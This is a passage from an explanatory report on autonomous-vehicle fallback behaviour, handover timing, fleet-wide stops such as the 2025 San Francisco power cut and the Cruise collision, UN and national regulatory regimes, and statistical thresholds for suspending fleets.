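Suppose the probe tip is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to process its sensor data, 0.1 seconds to decide and 0.3 seconds to start the recovery. The recovery then slows the drift steadily to zero over 1 second. The tip moves 0.25 metres during the delays and another 0.25 metres during the recovery, so the monitor has to act at least half a metre before the tip reaches any dangerous position.

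The cone's radius is only about 10 cm next to the coupler, so a tip drifting at that speed would leave the cone before the backup could stop the drift. The cone's surface can be the threshold for switching, but the hard limit must be further out. F3269 also distinguishes the bounds an aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts.

### Why the threshold for resuming should be different

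If a system leaves and resumes normal operation at the same threshold, small fluctuations can make it switch back and forth, a problem that Nagarajan and colleagues call "chattering". Suppose a car slows down whenever its camera and laser scanner disagree by more than half a metre about where a pedestrian is. If the disagreement varies between 0.45 and 0.55 metres, the car will keep braking and speeding up. A designer could prevent this by letting the car resume its normal speed only after the disagreement has stayed below 0.3 metres for 10 seconds.

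The alarm is another reason for caution because it is evidence that something is wrong, and one normal reading afterward may not rule out a fault. For example, a loose connector can work for a minute and then fail again.

Once a car has stopped, though, some of the risk of stopping has passed, and the choice is between waiting longer and moving off with a picture of its surroundings that may be wrong. On a quiet street, waiting adds little risk, so the threshold for resuming can be strict. In a fast lane, every extra second is dangerous, so creeping to the hard shoulder may be better even if the picture has not improved.

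The 2017 edition of F3269 suggests treating several recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. An aircraft that keeps dropping back during aerial refuelling should stop trying while it still has enough fuel to land.

### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over from a machine first has to build their own situation awareness. The operator in Tempe lacked it because she was looking at her phone.

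To illustrate a realistic delay, suppose a driver needs 1 second to look up, 4 seconds to work out where other road users are and how they are moving, and 1 second to decide and brake. A slower driver needs twice as long. The table gives the distance at which the warning must come for the car to stop in time when braking at 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Car brakes by itself after 0.5 s | Driver brakes after 6 s | Driver brakes after 12 s |
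|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 31 m | 107 m | 191 m |
| 130 km/h | 181 m | 380 m | 596 m |

This kind of handover suits problems the car can predict well in advance, such as the end of its approved area or roadworks marked on its map. It can't help with a pedestrian the car detects 40 metres away. The car also has to drive safely until the person is ready, and it may be unable to if its awareness has already failed. It needs another fallback in case the person never responds.

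The trigger should allow for slow drivers, not just average ones. If half of all drivers need more than 6 seconds to take over, a 6-second warning comes too late for them. Testers should also not treat hands on the wheel as proof of awareness. To measure how quickly awareness returns, they could freeze a simulator 2, 4 or 8 seconds after the warning and ask drivers what is in the next lane. Drivers should supervise the automation for some time before the warning, since supervising it can itself reduce awareness.

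A remote operator may start with no knowledge of the scene and has to learn about it through a video link. The system may also have to wait in a queue for an operator.

### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports no notable problems at the lights during the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

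Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and somebody had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the figures don't show how often a car got stuck at a dark traffic light. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that some cars stopped more than once.

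*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the power cut began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped car also delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes.

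SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that its records are incomplete. There were three obstructed emergency responses among 1,593 stops, or about one per 530 stops, which roughly indicates how much harm a stop can do on such a day. Neither account shows how many collisions, if any, the cars prevented by stopping. The case therefore provides evidence about W but almost none about L, so it does not show whether the cars were right to wait.

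It does show that W depends on how many cars stop together. The rule p > W/L treats each car separately, but cars with the same software may react to the same event in the same way. According to an article from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking one another. If crowding makes each stop ten times as harmful, a threshold of 1/200 becomes 1/20, and an alarm that is right 1% of the time no longer justifies stopping. A car cannot work this out from its own junction, so the operator has to tell it what the rest of the fleet is doing.

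Remote help can run short in the same way. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all 70 were on duty, each request took 30 seconds and all 829 cars asked for help at once, the last car would wait about 6 minutes. In a test with one car and one assistant, the wait would be 30 seconds. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often.

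After an operator suspends service, its cars take time to clear the streets. Reports to the city about Waymo and similar cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, as cars still out had to finish trips, park or return through the same dark junctions. An operator therefore needs a fleet-wide trigger, such as a limit on unanswered requests, that stops new trips before the queue builds up.

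A technical fault can also stop a fleet. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped one evening. Police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within 5 minutes, but nobody came. These cars had reached a stable stop, which is how a fallback usually ends, but in one of the places where stopping does the most harm.

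## How regulators can use the indicators to restrict or withdraw approval

When a fleet keeps stopping in dangerous places, a regulator has to decide whether it should stay on the road. A car's own trigger responds within seconds to what that car senses, while a regulator's trigger is based on the whole fleet's record over weeks or months. The regulator may then ban night driving, require a smaller fleet or withdraw the permit.

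Regulators may need to restrict a fleet even when each car responds correctly. Suppose cars slow down whenever their cameras and laser scanners disagree, and after a software update they do so three times as often. The increase suggests that the update has made the cars worse at perceiving the road. A fall in alarms doesn't necessarily mean the cars are safer, because the monitors may be missing more failures.

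### What the new UN rules require

The UN forum adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and they can object to it until the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a parallel text, takes effect only through national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that a signatory that cannot adopt such a text must notify the forum in writing and give the reason.

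Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, describes the main duties. A manufacturer has to:

- run a safety management system, with internal and external audits, for the whole life of the vehicle
- describe the operational design domain
- present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk
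- monitor its cars in service, and investigate and report safety-relevant events
- equip the cars to store safety data that others can retrieve in a standard format

Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft UN rules. The system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant" to its driving, which amounts to requiring awareness without specifying how accurate or how fast it must be. The last changes before the vote affected the fallback and data recording provisions, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) mentions no new performance limit. On this evidence, the UN rules set no numerical limit on errors in a car's perception of its surroundings.

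The drafters chose this approach deliberately. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This is reasonable because the tolerable error depends on the decision, as with the naval officers' limits of 800 and 400 metres. But each manufacturer must then propose its own measurements, and an authority will find it hard to compare fleets whose manufacturers measure different things.

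Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car industry trade group, told NHTSA that the draft's standard of a "competent and careful human driver" lacks objective measurement criteria. It wants regulators to develop performance metrics and acceptance criteria for specific scenarios. Its concern is partly legal, because US vehicle standards must be objective and measurable. A country with such a law can hardly make "detect relevant objects" a binding standard until someone sets numerical criteria for it.

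China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard requires a car to perform a "minimum risk maneuver" if the person meant to take over fails to do so.

### What manufacturers have to report

Under the UN rules, a car needs to reach a mitigated risk condition in several circumstances. A September 2026 UK paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists these as collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain and a failed handover to a person. The paper also treats the condition's definition and the duties that follow it as open questions.

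Manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards organisation, commented that the rules do not require a report if the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way, and do not define an unsafe place (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). On this reading, a car that stops in a middle lane, as some did in Wuhan, has reached the condition. The manufacturer might still have to report the stop for another reason, such as an injury.

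This omission matters because stopping in a bad place is often a sign of poor situation awareness. A car that had detected the traffic behind it, the kerb and the free space beside it could usually have stopped somewhere safer. If manufacturers reported where their cars stopped, regulators could count the stops in live lanes and look for an increase.

Other reporting duties depend on how severe the outcome is. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to counting injuries that need "medical attention", because that could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objects to counting crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, because minor damage to a sensor can make an automated car undrivable. Both objections are reasonable if the purpose is to count serious harm. But if the purpose is to measure awareness, a minor collision with a cyclist the car never detected may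 be as informative as a serious one.

Manufacturers also have to report performance problems that present an unreasonable risk, and the wording of the guidance could determine whether regulators see awareness indicators. One proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would delete references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding thresholds for exposure to hazards. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed that a problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk. This makes sense, because one late detection proves little. But if the manufacturer does the analysis and reports only when it finds an unreasonable risk, the regulator never sees the cases in which the manufacturer decided there was none.

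### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

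Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software's normal response to a side collision was to leave the traffic lane. One of the car's side cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

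The car perceived an impact but misinterpreted what had happened, which was a failure of comprehension. Clearing the lane would have been sensible after a light knock on the door. Here the fallback caused part of the harm, because the car tried to pull over just after it had misread the situation.

Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said it had seen video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

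On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that further testing posed an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

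Counting similar crashes would almost certainly have been too slow to reveal the fault. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven about 5 million miles. On those figures, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a regulator relying on the crash record would probably have had no warning.

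One collision was enough to justify action because every car ran much the same software. Cruise's safety case depended on its cars responding appropriately after hitting somebody, and this collision disproved that. A regulator can therefore act on a single event if it disproves a claim in the safety case, and needs statistics mainly for failures that even a safe fleet will occasionally have.

A simple rule could also have prevented the dragging. The draft UN global regulation requires a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. The Cruise car detected the collision but misclassified it, so this rule would have kept the car stationary. The Alliance objects that in many places no such agent arrives quickly. A car could then block a road for some time after a minor scrape, but the rule would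 work even when comprehension fails.

### Powers to restrict or suspend

The DMV could suspend Cruise immediately because California's regulations allow this when public safety is at stake. It had already used a milder measure in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation of a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine. Cruise agreed. Draft regulations that the DMV published in April 2025 would let it impose narrower restrictions, for example on fleet size or on where the cars drive. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

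The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, for example if it can no longer drive safely and legally by itself. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, compare their performance with published safety principles and report on it every year. Giving false or misleading safety information can be a crime, which addresses one of the problems in the Cruise case. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

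The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly approved drone flights beyond visual line of sight by granting individual waivers. In August 2025 it proposed general rules that would make oversight stricter as fleets grow. A delivery company could operate up to 100 drones at a time under a permit. For a larger fleet it would need a certificate, which would require a safety management system.

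| Regime | Who decides | Main measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV | Immediate suspension; revocation | In force; narrower restrictions proposed in April 2025 |
| UK | Transport secretary | Changing, suspending or withdrawing authorisation | Act passed in 2024; full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| US drones | FAA | Fleet limits; suspending or revoking permission | General rules proposed in August 2025 |

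None of these regimes specifies how many events would require a fleet to stop operating. Officials can therefore use their judgement, but a company cannot tell in advance what would make it lose its permit, and two officials might treat the same record differently.

Awareness indicators are well suited to partial restrictions because testers can calculate them separately for each condition. If a fleet's late detections double at night but stay the same by day, a regulator can ban night driving instead of suspending the whole service.

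### How many events should stop a fleet

Suppose a regulator tolerates 2 serious events per million km and reviews a fleet after each million. Even a fleet that exactly meets the limit will sometimes have more than 2, by chance. If events occur independently and the average is m, the probability of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

When m is 2, the probabilities of 0 to 5 events add up to 98.3%. If the regulator suspends at 6 or more events, it will therefore wrongly stop a compliant fleet in 1.7% of reviews. But a fleet that has become twice as dangerous averages 4 events and reaches 6 in only about 21% of reviews, so the regulator will usually miss the change.

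A lower threshold flags more of the dangerous fleets but also more of the safe ones. At a threshold of 4 events, the regulator would flag 57% of fleets with doubled rates and 14% of compliant fleets. That false-alarm rate is too high for a suspension but may be acceptable for a milder step, such as demanding recordings and an explanation.

Repeated reviews make both problems worse. If the fleet drives a million km a week and the threshold is 6, a compliant fleet has a 58% chance of being wrongly suspended at least once in a year. A fleet whose rate has doubled drives an average of 4.7 million km before the regulator catches it, and has about 19 serious events over that distance, compared with about 9 for a compliant fleet.

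More distance helps, and so does counting a more common type of event. For example, the regulator could also count late detections, in which the car detects a pedestrian or cyclist after the deadline in its awareness requirement. The following figures assume 100 late detections per million km, 50 times the rate of serious events.

| Evidence | Expected if compliant | Expected if doubled | Suspend at | Compliant fleet wrongly stopped | Doubled rate caught |
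|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious events in 1 million km | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| Serious events in 5 million km | 10 | 20 | 18 | 1.4% | 70% |
| Serious events in 10 million km | 20 | 40 | 31 | 1.3% | 94% |
| Late detections in 1 million km | 100 | 200 | 123 | 1.4% | Over 99.9% |

Tracking late detections would reveal a doubling within a million km almost every time, and even a 50% rise about 99% of the time.

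The calculation assumes that events are independent, but a fleet's events often share a cause. The power cut in San Francisco led to many of Waymo's 1,593 long stops within a few hours. If serious events always came in pairs, with the same average of 2 per million km, a compliant fleet would reach 6 events in 8% of reviews instead of 1.7%. A regulator should therefore group events by cause before comparing them with a threshold, and separately consider how much harm each cause did.

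### Whether a frequent indicator tracks harm

A count of late detections is useful only if it rises when serious harm does. Suppose that of the 100 late detections per million km, 20 involve pedestrians and 80 involve cyclists, and nearly all the serious events involve pedestrians. If an update doubles the late detections of pedestrians, serious harm nearly doubles, but the total rises only from 100 to 120, and a threshold of 123 detects the change just 40% of the time.

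Counting pedestrians separately raises this to 94%, because their number goes from 20 to 40 and the threshold would be 31. But if a regulator applied five separate counts, each with a 1.3% chance of wrongly stopping a compliant fleet, the combined chance would be over 6%. The regulator could reserve suspension for the items most closely linked to serious harm and use the others to start an inquiry.

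The link between late detections and serious events also has to stay the same after a software update. If one late detection in 50 leads to a serious event before an update and one in 25 does afterwards, for example because the new software brakes less hard, serious events double even though the rate of late detections hasn't changed. Checking the link takes a lot of driving. Over 10 million km, a fleet might have 1,000 late detections and 20 serious events, which suggests a ratio of 1 in 50. But with only 20 events, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 30.

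The European Commission has begun to test such indicators for the UN rules. Its October 2026 paper on safety performance indicators, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, separates lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading indicators, such as near misses. The dataset included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

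These scores are good, but they do not yet show that the indicators can predict how dangerous a fleet is. Vehicles are nearly always close together just before they collide, so a short distance partly describes the crash itself. A regulator would need to know whether fleets that often drive too close go on to have more crashes than fleets that do not.

A driverless car that measures its own distance to pedestrians records nothing for a pedestrian it has missed. The Cruise car could not have logged how close it was to the woman's legs because it was not tracking them. To find such failures, engineers have to calculate these indicators from reconstructed recordings or outside instruments.

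### Who sets the thresholds and who holds the data

A manufacturer knows its system best, but it has a reason to set a loose threshold. A regulator has no such incentive, though it may not know enough to set a sensible limit for each design. A single limit for every design could penalise a car that detects pedestrians a little late but brakes much sooner.

The regulator can decide how much serious harm it will tolerate and have the manufacturer derive thresholds for its indicators from that limit. The manufacturer shows its calculations in the safety case, and the regulator checks them. Before deployment, both sides agree what will happen if the fleet crosses each threshold. The thresholds must be proposed before the results are known, because otherwise the manufacturer can always choose ones that its cars have met.

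Regulators will also need a common vocabulary, and the UN guidance may supply part of it. Its May 2026 draft contains reporting templates that define thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). These thresholds determine which events a manufacturer must report, but a regulator would still have to decide how many reports should lead to a restriction.

The manufacturer holds nearly all the data. According to Sidley's summary of the draft global regulation, the stored data are protected against manipulation and others can retrieve them electronically, but the manufacturer also supplies the information needed to interpret them. The data need to include enough detail about how the software interpreted the car's surroundings. In the Cruise case, a record that the car "performed a fallback after a collision" would have concealed the error. An investigator would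 need to know what the software identified as the object the car had hit, and see the camera images that contradicted it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns of risks to commercial secrets and personal privacy. Continuous video from a whole fleet would record many people unconnected to the investigation. A regulator could instead collect counts for the whole fleet, along with the distance driven in each condition, and require recordings only for serious events and a random sample of ordinary driving.

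Regulators also have to share data across borders, because under Regulation No. 185 one country can grant an approval that others recognise. A fleet's weakness may therefore appear in a country whose authority did not examine the safety case. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging information about relevant scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, manufacturers already send crash reports to NHTSA, which asked in 2026 to renew this scheme for three years, with fewer reporting burdens and more emphasis on safety-critical information.

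### How a firm could tune its cars to the indicator

Once regulators can withdraw a company's permit because of an indicator, its engineers have a reason to improve the figure, and they can do so without making the cars safer. Suppose the indicator is the distance at which a car first adds a pedestrian to its list of objects. The company could lower the confidence required to list an object from 50% to 5%. Pedestrians would appear on the list sooner and the figure would improve, but the car would brake no earlier if the planning software ignored objects with such low confidence. Testers can prevent this by measuring the distance when the planning software can first act on the detection.

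A company could also meet the limit by adding easier driving. Suppose its cars have 4 serious events per million km in the city, twice the limit, and none on empty motorways. If it adds a million km of motorway driving for every million in the city, the average falls to 2 and the fleet complies, although its cars are no safer in the city. The regulator should compare rates within each condition, such as city streets at night.

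Cars that stop at the slightest doubt will have fewer late detections while moving, but they will cause more harm by stopping. If the regulator also tracks unsafe stops, it will notice when a company improves one figure by making the other worse.

Engineers who spend a year reducing one indicator will naturally find changes that affect that indicator more than anything else. The indicator gradually becomes less closely related to harm, even if everybody reports it honestly.

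Independent checks can reveal both problems. An authority could film a few junctions with its own cameras, calculate when each car should have detected each pedestrian and compare the results with the company's figures. It should choose the junctions at random and keep them secret so that the company can't tune its software for those places. It could also change its simulated test scenes between reviews.

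The authority can check for missing reports by comparing the company's reports with records from police, hospitals and fire services. If those records contain 50 events that the company should have reported, and it reported all 50, the authority can be 95% confident that the company is leaving out fewer than about 6% of events of that kind. This works only for events that come to somebody else's attention, which a car detecting a pedestrian half a second late would not do by itself.

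### The case for judging outcomes alone

The need for all this checking strengthens the argument for ignoring awareness and judging fleets only by the harm they do. The public cares about deaths and injuries, not how accurately a car represents its surroundings. Collisions are harder to redefine than late detections, and they can be measured the same way whether a car uses a list of objects or steers with a single neural network. Judging only harm also leaves engineers free to reduce it in ways the indicators weren't designed to measure. For instance, a car that drives slowly past parked vehicles may need less information about its surroundings than a faster one.

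For large fleets this argument is fairly strong. Under the assumptions above, a regulator could detect a doubling of serious events in most months for a fleet that drives 10 million km a month. If the fleet's indicators looked bad for a long time but its collision record remained excellent, the regulator should suspect that the indicators were wrong.

A regulator that relies on outcomes acts too late, because it can count harm only after people have suffered it. The rarer and more severe the harm, the longer the count takes. Software updates shorten the time available. If a company changes its software every month, last year's record covers versions the cars no longer run, and evidence about the new version starts from almost nothing. From late detections, a regulator could tell within a million km whether an update had worsened the car's situation awareness.

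The same problem arises with new fleets and with rare faults in established ones. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology. An authority that approves a fleet with a short record can at first limit the number of cars and the conditions they drive in, then relax those limits as the evidence grows.

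Collision records also do little to show when a suspended fleet can return, because cars that aren't driving produce no new collision data. The company can put trained safety drivers in the cars and measure late detections again on the same streets, with the drivers preventing most of the harm. If the rate of late detections has returned to 100 per million km, an authority could let a few cars drive without safety drivers until there is enough collision data to judge them.
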